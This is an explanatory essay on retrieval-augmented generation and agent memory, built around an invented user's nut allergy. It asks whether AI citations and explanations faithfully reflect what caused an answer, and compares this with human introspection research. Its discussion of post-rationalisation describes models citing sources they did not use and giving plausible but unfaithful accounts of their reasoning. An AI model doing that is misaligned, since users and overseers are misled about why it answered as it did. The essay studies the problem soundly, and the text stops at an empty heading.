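# Recorded reasons and after-the-fact explanations in AI systems that retrieve information

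## How an AI system retrieves information before it answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks things up before it answers. A separate search component selects a few documents or notes from a store that seem relevant to the request and adds them to the text that a language model receives. The language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, then writes the answer. Companies use RAG to answer questions from client files or product catalogues. Chat assistants use a similar method to recall information about their users.

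Designers use retrieval because a model's own knowledge stops updating when its training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting problems. The model has no information about yesterday's news or a client's files, further training is expensive and can damage the model's existing abilities, and the model cannot point to the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right. A system that retrieves has at least a list of what it fetched, and an explanation can start from that list.

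For example, an assistant might remember facts about its users. In March, a user named Ana mentions that she is allergic to tree nuts. At other times she has told it that she likes Italian food and prefers not to eat late. In June she writes, "Plan my dinner for Friday." The assistant proposes mushroom risotto and lemon sorbet, and Ana asks why.

### From the store to the answer

The system's builders fill the store before anyone asks a question. Most documents are too long to give to the model whole, so software cuts them into chunks, and each chunk becomes an item, the unit that the system can later retrieve. Cutting at a fixed length is quick but can separate text that belongs together. If the cut falls between the name of a cake and the line "contains almonds", a later search may return one without the other. Some systems therefore have a language model choose the boundaries.

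Along with the text, the software can keep item metadata, which is structured data about where the item came from. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps headings, timestamps and authorship at this stage. Useful metadata for the note about Ana's allergy would include the date of the conversation and whether she stated the allergy herself or a model inferred it.

The system then turns the request into a query, the text it searches with. In the simplest systems, the query is the request itself. Others rewrite the request, split it into parts, or have a model draft an imaginary answer and search with that, since a document usually resembles an answer more than a question. In Ana's case, a search for "quick Italian dinner" will probably return her taste in food, while a search for "what Ana can and cannot eat" is more likely to find her allergy. Some systems also decide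 at this point whether to search at all. Tang and colleagues observe that when a step like this goes wrong, the only visible effect is a weaker answer, which doesn't show where the problem arose.

The retriever, which scores the items and selects some of them, usually works in one of two ways. The first, sparse retrieval, counts matching words. Its standard method, BM25, is old but needs little compute and still performs well. Tang and colleagues cite a study of retrieval for language modelling in which it beat three popular dense retrievers. However, BM25 fails on paraphrase. The query "food restrictions" shares no words with a note that says "allergic to tree nuts", so BM25 gives the note a score of zero.

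Dense retrieval handles paraphrase better. A neural network turns the query *q* and each item *d* into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and is trained so that texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. The score is usually the inner product of the two embeddings, *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*), which is calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Searching a large store stays fast because the network can process every item in advance.

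Many systems search by both embedding similarity and word matching, then merge the rankings. One way to merge them, reciprocal rank fusion, gives an item 1/(*k* + *r*) points for ranking *r*-th in a list, where *k* is a constant, and adds up the item's points across lists. A second, slower model may then reorder the leading candidates. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a working system for scientific documents that pools candidates from both searches, retrieving more than it needs, then reranks the pool and passes on the top results.

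The remaining items go into the context, the text that the language model works from when it writes, along with the system's instructions and the conversation so far. Because the context has limited space and models use material less well when it is long, some systems trim or summarise the items first. The model may then receive something different from what was stored. For example, "Ana: tree-nut allergy, mild, diagnosed 2019" could become "has an allergy".

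The model now writes its answer, and the system may instruct it to cite a source for each claim. AquiLLM's software accepts only citations to passages that the retrieval tools returned, and clicking a citation opens the source document with the passage highlighted. This rule excludes invented references, but a cited passage still may not support the sentence next to it, which is presumably why the interface makes the passage easy to check.

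In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of these steps in advance. In an agentic system, the model chooses during the run whether to search, what query to use, and when to stop. The stages are the same, but which items turn up now depends partly on the model's choice of query, which the retriever's scores cannot explain.

### When the system writes its own store

Agent memory is a store of facts and experiences that the agent writes and later retrieves from, whereas a document collection usually exists before the system does. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe three memory operations. Formation turns selected parts of an interaction into candidate memories. Evolution merges these with existing ones, resolving conflicts and discarding what seems useless. Retrieval fetches the relevant memories when the agent has to act. Search works largely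 as it does in RAG, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two has blurred. In practice, agent memory differs because the agent's own activity keeps changing the store.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes internal memory of a user, which training embeds in the model, from external memory, which a separate system stores and the agent retrieves. Only external memory contains separate items that software can log as it selects them. In the usual external design, according to *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), a language model first extracts facts from past dialogue. For each new question, a similarity search then picks the few closest facts, and the system adds them to the prompt with the question. The search therefore often runs on a model's interpretation of what the user said.

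In ChatGPT, a lot can happen at the writing stage. Its first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, typically after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the background process that has since taken over much of this work. The process draws on many past chats, builds a picture of the user without waiting for a request to remember, and updates it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. It could save a fact like Ana's allergy from a passing remark and reword it several times before June.

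The system also has to retrieve a stored fact at the right moment. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test around a situation very like Ana's. Each of its 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with a later request whose right answer depends on that fact, although the two texts have little in common on the surface. In one task, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long series of conversations, added 38 more sessions after it, and then tested the system with both a direct question about the fact and the indirect request.

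When asked directly, the six memory systems recalled between 76% and 100% of the facts, depending on the system and its embeddings. On the indirect requests, none of them gave a suitable answer more than 14.4% of the time, and a plain RAG system did best with 16.0%. The same language model reached 84.0% when the researchers put the fact in its context. So the stores held most of the facts and the model could usually apply them, but the retriever seldom retrieved them. The fact reached the context in at most 12.0% of the indirect tasks.

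These figures describe hard cases. Li and colleagues threw out 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the request too closely, and one model, GPT-5-mini, both wrote the answers and graded them. A request to plan dinner is closer to a note about a food allergy than a request for macarons is, so Ana's odds should be better. But the order of events is the same for her. Li and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified form, as

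*a* = LLM(*q*, Retrieve(*M*, *q*))

where *M* is the store, *q* the request and *a* the answer. The retriever has to settle what is relevant before the language model, the only part that knows what goes into a macaron, has seen any of the stored facts.

They also replaced the search with a profile of at most 200 lines, which the system updated after each session and gave to the model with every request. This raised the score to 68.8%. With such a profile, whether the model sees the allergy depends on an earlier decision about what belongs in the profile, not on Ana's request.

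### What the model already knows

A model may answer from the retrieved text or from what it learned in training, and the two sometimes disagree. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them for the capital. Across 31 models and six kinds of fact, the models gave the answer from training instead of the one in the text 24% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often. The rate also depended heavily on wording. Changing a plain question to an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could shift a model's reliance on its training by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80).

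The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems of late 2026, and a false sentence on its own is not much like a retrieved document. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated the same claim, every model followed the context more. The 24% is therefore a poor guide to how often a good RAG system ignores its documents. Even in a good RAG system, though, having a statement in the context does not establish where the answer comes from.

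No model learned about Ana's allergy in training, so there is no such conflict in her case. Training instead supplies the link between the allergy and the food, such as the fact that macarons contain almonds. It also supplies ordinary suggestions, which may happen to be safe. The test by Li and colleagues shows a slight sign of this second effect. In one plain RAG configuration, the relevant fact reached the context in 1 of the 125 tasks, yet 12 answers passed. If the grading was right, at least 11 of those answers were suitable without the stored fact.

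### What Ana is asking

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace the behaviour of AI agents, distinguishes between what happened during a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. In a system with a memory, "what happened" covers two events that may be months apart: storing an item and selecting it. Explaining why such a system gave an answer therefore involves four questions.

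The June request does not show why the item was stored in March. Ana may have asked the assistant to remember her allergy, or a background process may have picked it out of a conversation about restaurants.

Whether the system selects an item for the context depends on the query, the scores, any filters, and the other candidate items. The system can select an item because that item is highly relevant or because the store has nothing better.

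An item in the context influenced the answer if the answer would have been different without it. Mushroom risotto and lemon sorbet do not normally contain nuts, and a model might suggest them to anybody who likes Italian food. If it would have suggested them to Ana without the note about her nut allergy, the note did not influence the answer, even though it was in the context.

A retrieved item supports a statement in the answer if the item's content gives good reason to believe the statement. For example, a note that Ana is allergic to tree nuts supports the statement that she should avoid almond cake. Anyone can check this by comparing the note with the statement, without knowing how the system ran.

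A note can cause a claim without supporting it. Suppose the assistant also rules out peanut sauce, saying that Ana is allergic to peanuts. Peanuts are legumes, so the note may well have caused this claim without supporting it. Or suppose that a model misread the conversation in March and stored her sister's allergy as Ana's. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory like this can cause an action while supporting nothing. A note can also fully support the menu without having had any effect on it.

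Ana can't tell from the menu alone which of these cases she is in. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists separate ways an agent's use of memory can fail: the agent may not retrieve the relevant item, may retrieve it but apply it wrongly, or may answer correctly from the model's prior knowledge without using memory. In the last case, Ana gets a safe dinner and has no reason to suspect a problem until she makes a different request, such as one for macarons.

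To find out more, she needs an explanation, which can come from two sources. One is a record that the software makes as it selects the items. Some products show users a small part of such a record. For example, Anthropic says that when Claude searches a user's earlier chats, the search appears in the current chat as a tool call, the entry for a request that the model makes to other software.

The other source is an account written afterwards, often by the model itself. When Ana types her question, the system runs the model again with the earlier exchange in its context, and the model writes that it kept nuts off the menu because of her allergy. That sentence is a post-hoc explanation, meaning any account of a behaviour given after it, whether accurate or not. It may be right, but it comes from a new run of the model, which could have written the same sentence even if the allergy had played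 no part in the choice of risotto.

Users cannot always tell whether they are seeing a recorded reason or an after-the-fact explanation. For example, ChatGPT may list "Sources" below an answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory that helped personalise it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* does not explain how the system determines that these sources influenced the answer. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

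An explanation can convince Ana without being faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. Is a record made at the moment of selection more faithful than an explanation someone writes later? And how does transparency by design, where the system's own operation produces readable reasons, differ from rationalisation, where a plausible explanation is fitted to the result by a process that doesn't track its causes?

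## What makes an account of a system faithful

Ana knows that her allergy is real, so she will probably believe an explanation that mentions it, even if the explanation is unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce text that resembles them, but nothing guarantees that this text matches the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high, such as when a judge believes an unfaithful explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

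A faithful explanation need not give a good reason. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), faithfulness concerns what the model does. Whether the model's conclusion is justified is a separate matter. If the assistant had stored Ana's sister's allergy as Ana's own, an explanation that cited the mistaken note could still be faithful.

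Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a test. They imagine a system that is meant to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

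A more promising test compares the explanation with the system's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the assistant left out nuts because of the note, the explanation should help an observer predict what happens to the menus when somebody deletes the note. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a stricter standard, which requires the steps in the explanation to match those inside the model, not only the outputs to match. For example, one assistant might check Ana's note every time, while another never suggests nuts to anybody. Both could give her the same menus for years, but "because you are allergic" would be true of only the first.

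Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the model's real process, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. The allergy explanation might be reliable for desserts and much less so for soups, which seldom contain nuts.

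This view suits summaries of a long process better than it suits single log entries. If a log gives 0.71 as a note's similarity score, either the retriever computed that score or it did not. Faithfulness becomes a matter of degree when somebody offers the score as the explanation of a whole menu.

### Faithful about what?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that an evaluator can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim, and that common kinds of explanation don't specify which claim they make. Suppose a tool picks out one note in the context as the reason for an answer. A reader could take this to mean that the model needed the note, or that the note alone would have been enough. Researchers have a measure for each reading. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its answer given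 the whole input *x*, and let *R* be the part of the input that the explanation picks out.

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing *R* makes the answer worse, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only *R* does the answer little harm. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

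In an invented example, Ana asks a model whether she can eat an almond cake, and it answers no. Its context holds three notes. Note A records her tree-nut allergy, note B restates it, and note C records that a dessert once put her in hospital.

| Notes in the context | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| B and C (A removed) | 0.93 |
| A alone | 0.75 |
| A and B (C removed) | 0.80 |
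| C alone | 0.30 |

C is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.15, while removing A lowers it by only 0.02. A is better by sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.20 when only A is kept and by 0.65 when only C is kept. Both measures are valid, but they test different claims, so whoever offers an explanation has to decide which claim they are making.

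In a system that retrieves information, the most important difference of this kind is between why an item was selected and how it influenced the output. "The retriever ranked the allergy note second, with a score of 0.71" may be an exact account of how the note got into the context, but it doesn't show whether the note affected the menu. A correct account of how the model used the note would likewise leave out why the retriever picked it over other notes. Either account can be faithful about its own question and still mislead a reader who takes it as an answer to the other.

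Sometimes a rule sets out what an account must include. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down for credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons in a notice must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can be faithful about which factors mattered without describing how they affected the decision.

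### The same citation, faithful or not

A citation is a very short explanation of where a statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, define when such an explanation is faithful. A citation that links a statement to a document has to meet three conditions:

1. The document is among those that the system retrieved as context.
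2. The document supports the claim behind the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the claim.

A cited document has to support "the claim behind the statement", because the cited words are often only a fragment. In an answer about penguins, a citation may follow the word "tallest", but the document has to support the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

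Most evaluations of citations check only the second condition, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. In their main example of what this misses, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The first retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and the second praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document.

The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But the model may have produced an answer it learned in training and then looked for a document that agreed. The citation is still correct, and a reader who follows it will find the supporting sentence, but it misreports where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes it as writing the answer first and then attaching whatever passage looks close enough.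 If the model had attached the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it, the citation would also be incorrect, and a reader could catch the mistake.

A reader cannot detect a citation that is correct but unfaithful, because the question, documents, answer and citation are identical to those in the faithful case, and only the model's process differs. Evaluating faithfulness therefore requires evidence about that process, either from inside the model or from running it again under changed conditions.

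Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract and add two conditions that any faithful citation should meet in practice. First, if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one from another source, such as a different document or what it learned in training. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

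The second half of the first condition makes it hard to check. If the model gives the same answer after the document is altered, it may never have used the document, or it may have used the document the first time and something else the second time. Wallat and colleagues think that current methods for examining a model's internals are not good enough to settle this, and they leave the condition untested. They tested the second condition, which requires only inputs and outputs, by planting words from an answer in unrelated documents. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a citation that meets both may still be a post-rationalisation.

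### Testing influence by removal

The requirement of a causal effect needs a test of its own, and the obvious one is to remove the document, run the system again and see whether the answer changes. Since a model can answer differently from one run to the next, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states the test in probabilities. For a claim *c* and a retrieved document *d*, the counterfactual attribution score is

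CAS(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

In an invented example, 96% of dinner menus are free of nuts when the model has Ana's allergy note, and 90% are when it does not. The note's score is only 0.06 because the model seldom puts nuts in a dinner anyway. For requests about French biscuits, the figures are 95% and 10%, so the score is 0.85. The same note can therefore affect one answer a great deal and another hardly at all.

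Whoever runs the test has to choose what counts as *c*. Without the note, the model might replace the lemon sorbet with panna cotta. In that case, the note influenced the choice of dessert but not whether the meal was safe, which is presumably what Ana cares about. It also matters where the note is removed from. Deleting it from the context leaves the other items unchanged, but deleting it from the store lets the retriever fill the gap with the next-ranked item, which may be another note about the same allergy.

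### Two documents with the same fact

The removal test can fail when two items in the context both record the allergy. Removing either one changes nothing, because the model still has the other, so each item scores about zero. By this test, neither item influenced the answer, even if the model would have suggested macarons had both been removed.

Long documents such as financial reports tend to state the same fact more than once, for example by repeating a chart's figures in the text or the summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about such documents in *One Fact, Many Places*. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location listed as its source. Two human reviewers found copies that the first count missed, which suggests the true share is nearer a third.

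Yuan and colleagues then gave four models pages that contained such a fact in at least two places. When they covered only the listed location, between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every location they knew of, between 20% and 53% stayed correct. So for roughly half of the correct answers (41% to 56%), covering one location made the passage look unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact in it. Covering random lines of the same area had a much smaller effect, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and were chosen because the pages contained copies of the fact.

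Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In the standard example, two marksmen fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither shot caused the death, which is absurd. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of causation along these lines, later suggested that in such cases the two shots together may be the cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright instead proposed that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Each shot counts as a cause under this definition, because it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient to kill the victim but would not have been sufficient without that shot.

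Both ideas can be tested by experiment. Following Lewis, an investigator can remove both notes at once to see whether the answer depended on the fact they share. Following Wright, the investigator can remove the second note first, then see whether the answer changes when the first is removed too. It is hard to know which items to group. Ten retrieved items form 1,023 possible groups, so in practice a person or a model has to read the items to find the duplicates.

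Even a complete set of removals can't show which passage a model read. Suppose the second marksman was ready to fire but held back on seeing the victim fall. Only the first shot caused the death, but the victim would still have died without it. Similarly, a model that takes the fact from note A and ignores note B answers correctly with either note alone and fails when both are removed, just like a model that draws on both. Yuan and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether the answer needs one particular passage, whether it depends on the fact, and which passage the model read. Removing one passage answers the first question and removing every copy answers the second, but no combination of removals answers the third.

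### A document that confirms what the model knew

In the Berlin example, the second copy of the fact is in the model. If an investigator removes the document, the model can answer from its training, and the score is again close to zero. This time the investigator can't complete the experiment by removing the other copy, because nobody can switch off one fact in a model's training as easily as they can delete a passage. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about outputs, noting that when a document overlaps with the training data, an answer from the document looks like an answer from training.

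Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced the fact instead of removing it. They took answers that contained a date or another number, changed that value throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the new value is following the passages, and one that repeats the old value is answering from training. Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from training.

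Abbas and colleagues also checked whether removing passages could have found the same claims. For each method, they calculated how often it would correctly distinguish between a claim that came from training and one that came from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. They explain the poor result by saying that removing a passage takes away some of the support for an answer without forcing the model to choose between two values.

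Replacing a fact in a passage can also fail if the original remains elsewhere in it. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give the model the original year, and the researchers would wrongly count its answer as coming from training. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from training.

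A model that can produce a claim without any passages may still rely on a passage when given one. One seven-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the tested claims without passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

The replacement test also doesn't show exactly what happened in the original run, where the passage and the training agreed. It shows which source prevails when they disagree, and the result depends on how strange the new value is. The same model kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the date was shifted by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when it was shifted by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's output gave the altered value, added the learned one, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Replacement is better than removal at showing that a document can determine an answer. When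 the document and the training agree, inputs and outputs alone may not reveal whether the document did determine it.

### Influence without support

An item can also pass the removal test without supporting the answer. If the assistant rules out peanut sauce because of the note about Ana's tree-nut allergy, the test correctly detects the note's influence, but a high score isn't evidence that the note supports the answer.

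In a related case from Wallat and colleagues, the model uses a document stating that Bonn is no longer the capital and cites it for the statement that Berlin is. The document does not contain that statement, so the citation is unfaithful by their definition, even though the model really used the document. This makes more sense given what readers expect from a citation, though it would seem odd if faithfulness meant matching the process. Abbas and colleagues observe that a citation conveys both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. The Bonn document produced the statement about Berlin but does not support it, so a log entry that listed the document only as an influence would be accurate.

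The distinction is older than these experiments. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) called attribution "corroborative" when it concerns support and "contributive" when it concerns influence, and noted that different research communities had developed the two kinds. The survey of agent provenance by Wang and colleagues sharpens the distinction by stating what evidence would establish each relation. It also separates both from the simpler fact that the software gave the model an item.

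| Relation | When it holds | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied the item to a step of the run | Read the log |
| Depend-on | With the item absent or different, the step would have gone differently | Run the step again with the item removed or changed |
| Support | The item's content, taken as given, is a good enough reason to accept the statement | Compare the two texts |

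"Use" is weaker here than in ordinary English. A step can use ten passages in this sense but depend on only one. Logs can record use directly, but dependence always has to be inferred, and duplicates and prior knowledge make that inference difficult.

Support also requires a judgement, but of a different kind. Wang and colleagues ask evaluators to fix in advance how strong a reason has to be, because people with different thresholds will disagree about the same pair of texts. They also take the item's content as given, so a note that wrongly says Ana has her sister's allergy still supports the statement that Ana should avoid almonds, although both are false. A false memory fails to support an answer only if its content would be no reason for that answer even if true. When someone discovers the error, the survey's scheme adds a link showing that new evidence contradicts the note and keeps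 the link showing that the note drove the action.

Checking whether an item supports a claim cannot reveal whether the item influenced it, because support depends only on the two texts. Abbas and colleagues tested a standard program that judges whether one text follows from another. On all six models, it did no better than guessing at finding the claims that came from training. An item can support a claim even if the model never saw the item. A cookbook that the assistant never opened supports the statement that macarons contain almonds as well as a copy of the same page in its context does.

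## Rationalisation and transparency by design

To explain what a note did, an account has to use information about the run itself, not only the note and the answer. People usually call an account a rationalisation if it only fits the result.

In psychiatry, rationalisation has a narrower meaning. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) quotes a diagnostic manual that defines it as concealing one's true motives behind reassuring or self-serving but incorrect explanations. This definition suits AI systems badly, because a language model may have no motive to conceal and its explanation may happen to be correct. The way the explanation is produced does carry over, so a rationalisation in an AI system is an explanation fitted to make a behaviour look reasonable, by a process that does not track what caused the behaviour.

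We can test whether an explanation process tracks the real cause of an output by changing that cause, keeping the output and everything else visible the same, and checking whether the explanation changes. In the earlier example, two assistants give Ana the same menus, one because it checks her allergy note and the other because it never suggests nuts to anybody. If both write that they left out nuts because of her allergy, the process fails the test. It would have passed if the second assistant had written that the menu would have been the same without the note.

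An account can fail this test and still be right most of the time. Let *v* stand for everything that the writer of the account can see, including the answer, and *c* for the real cause. If the account depends only on *v*, it will be the same whichever cause was at work. The writer does best by always naming the cause that most often lies behind answers of that kind, and the chance of being right is at most

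max Pr(*c* | *v*), taken over the possible causes *c*

If an allergy note is the reason for 90% of the nut-free menus that look like Ana's, a model that always gives the note as the reason will be right 90% of the time, but it will have no way to identify the cases where it is wrong.

### How well people explain their own choices

Psychologists studied accounts of this kind in people long before language models produced them. The best-known results appear in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain the choice, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected them.

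In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They wrote instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them. These reports matched the real effects poorly. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

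An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes closer to the sensitivity test. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of them credited this useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

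Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, such as the sheerness of stockings rather than their place on a table. If so, somebody who wasn't in the experiment should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. They judged the applicant and then reported how each fact had influenced them. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how facts like these would influence a person.

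For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations fell to between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson would count people as aware of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. An accurate report is therefore not enough to show that people know what influenced them, and the same applies to the model that is right nine times out of ten.

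Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, developed a way to detect when an individual gives reasons that cannot be true. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count included everyone who reported a suspicion afterwards. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made.

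Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the others in emotion, detail or confidence.

This reverses the sensitivity test, because the researchers keep the cause of the choice the same and change the outcome that the participant sees. An explanation that tracked the cause would not change with the photograph, but some participants' explanations did. Hall and other members of the group repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled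 out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them.

### Objections to the human evidence

An experimenter can call a person's explanation wrong only after establishing the real cause, and critics doubt that the stocking study did so. Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that people may have examined the stockings from left to right. Position would then correlate with the choice without causing it, and people who denied its influence may have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves considered a similar explanation, that shoppers tend to hold off on the first items they see.

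*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This argument may successfully defend introspection, but it would not help Ana, because she is asking what caused her menu.

Smith and Miller (1978) raised other objections in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute, and had used inappropriate statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended studying the conditions under which people have this access, instead of whether they have it at all.

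Nisbett and Wilson had also listed several weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better. The factor they varied was often only one of several causes, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. People may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

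Two later studies looked for better conditions. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students. Before some of the photographs were shown again, an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes taking the student back through the choice, asking how they had looked and decided but never why. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after an interview, compared with 16 of 48 without one. The interviewer knew which photographs were false, which weakens the result. A person who notices a swap remembers which face they chose, but may still be mistaken about what drew them to it.

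*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. In each of three studies, 300 Americans made 100 choices apiece between two homes or two films that varied on nine listed attributes, such as size or quality of plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and received a bonus for accuracy guessed the weights less well, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these participants knew something about their own choices that an observer could not work out.

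The conditions favoured accurate reporting, because the attributes were in plain view and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Many people also relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded (0.75, 0.82 and 0.52). Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their full method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

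People can sometimes report the causes of a choice after making it, and at other times they fluently explain a choice they never made. Researchers can't tell from these findings about people how language models behave, so they have to test the models directly. But the photograph experiment shows that detail and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, since raters saw the same amount of both in true and false cases.

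### Justifying and explaining

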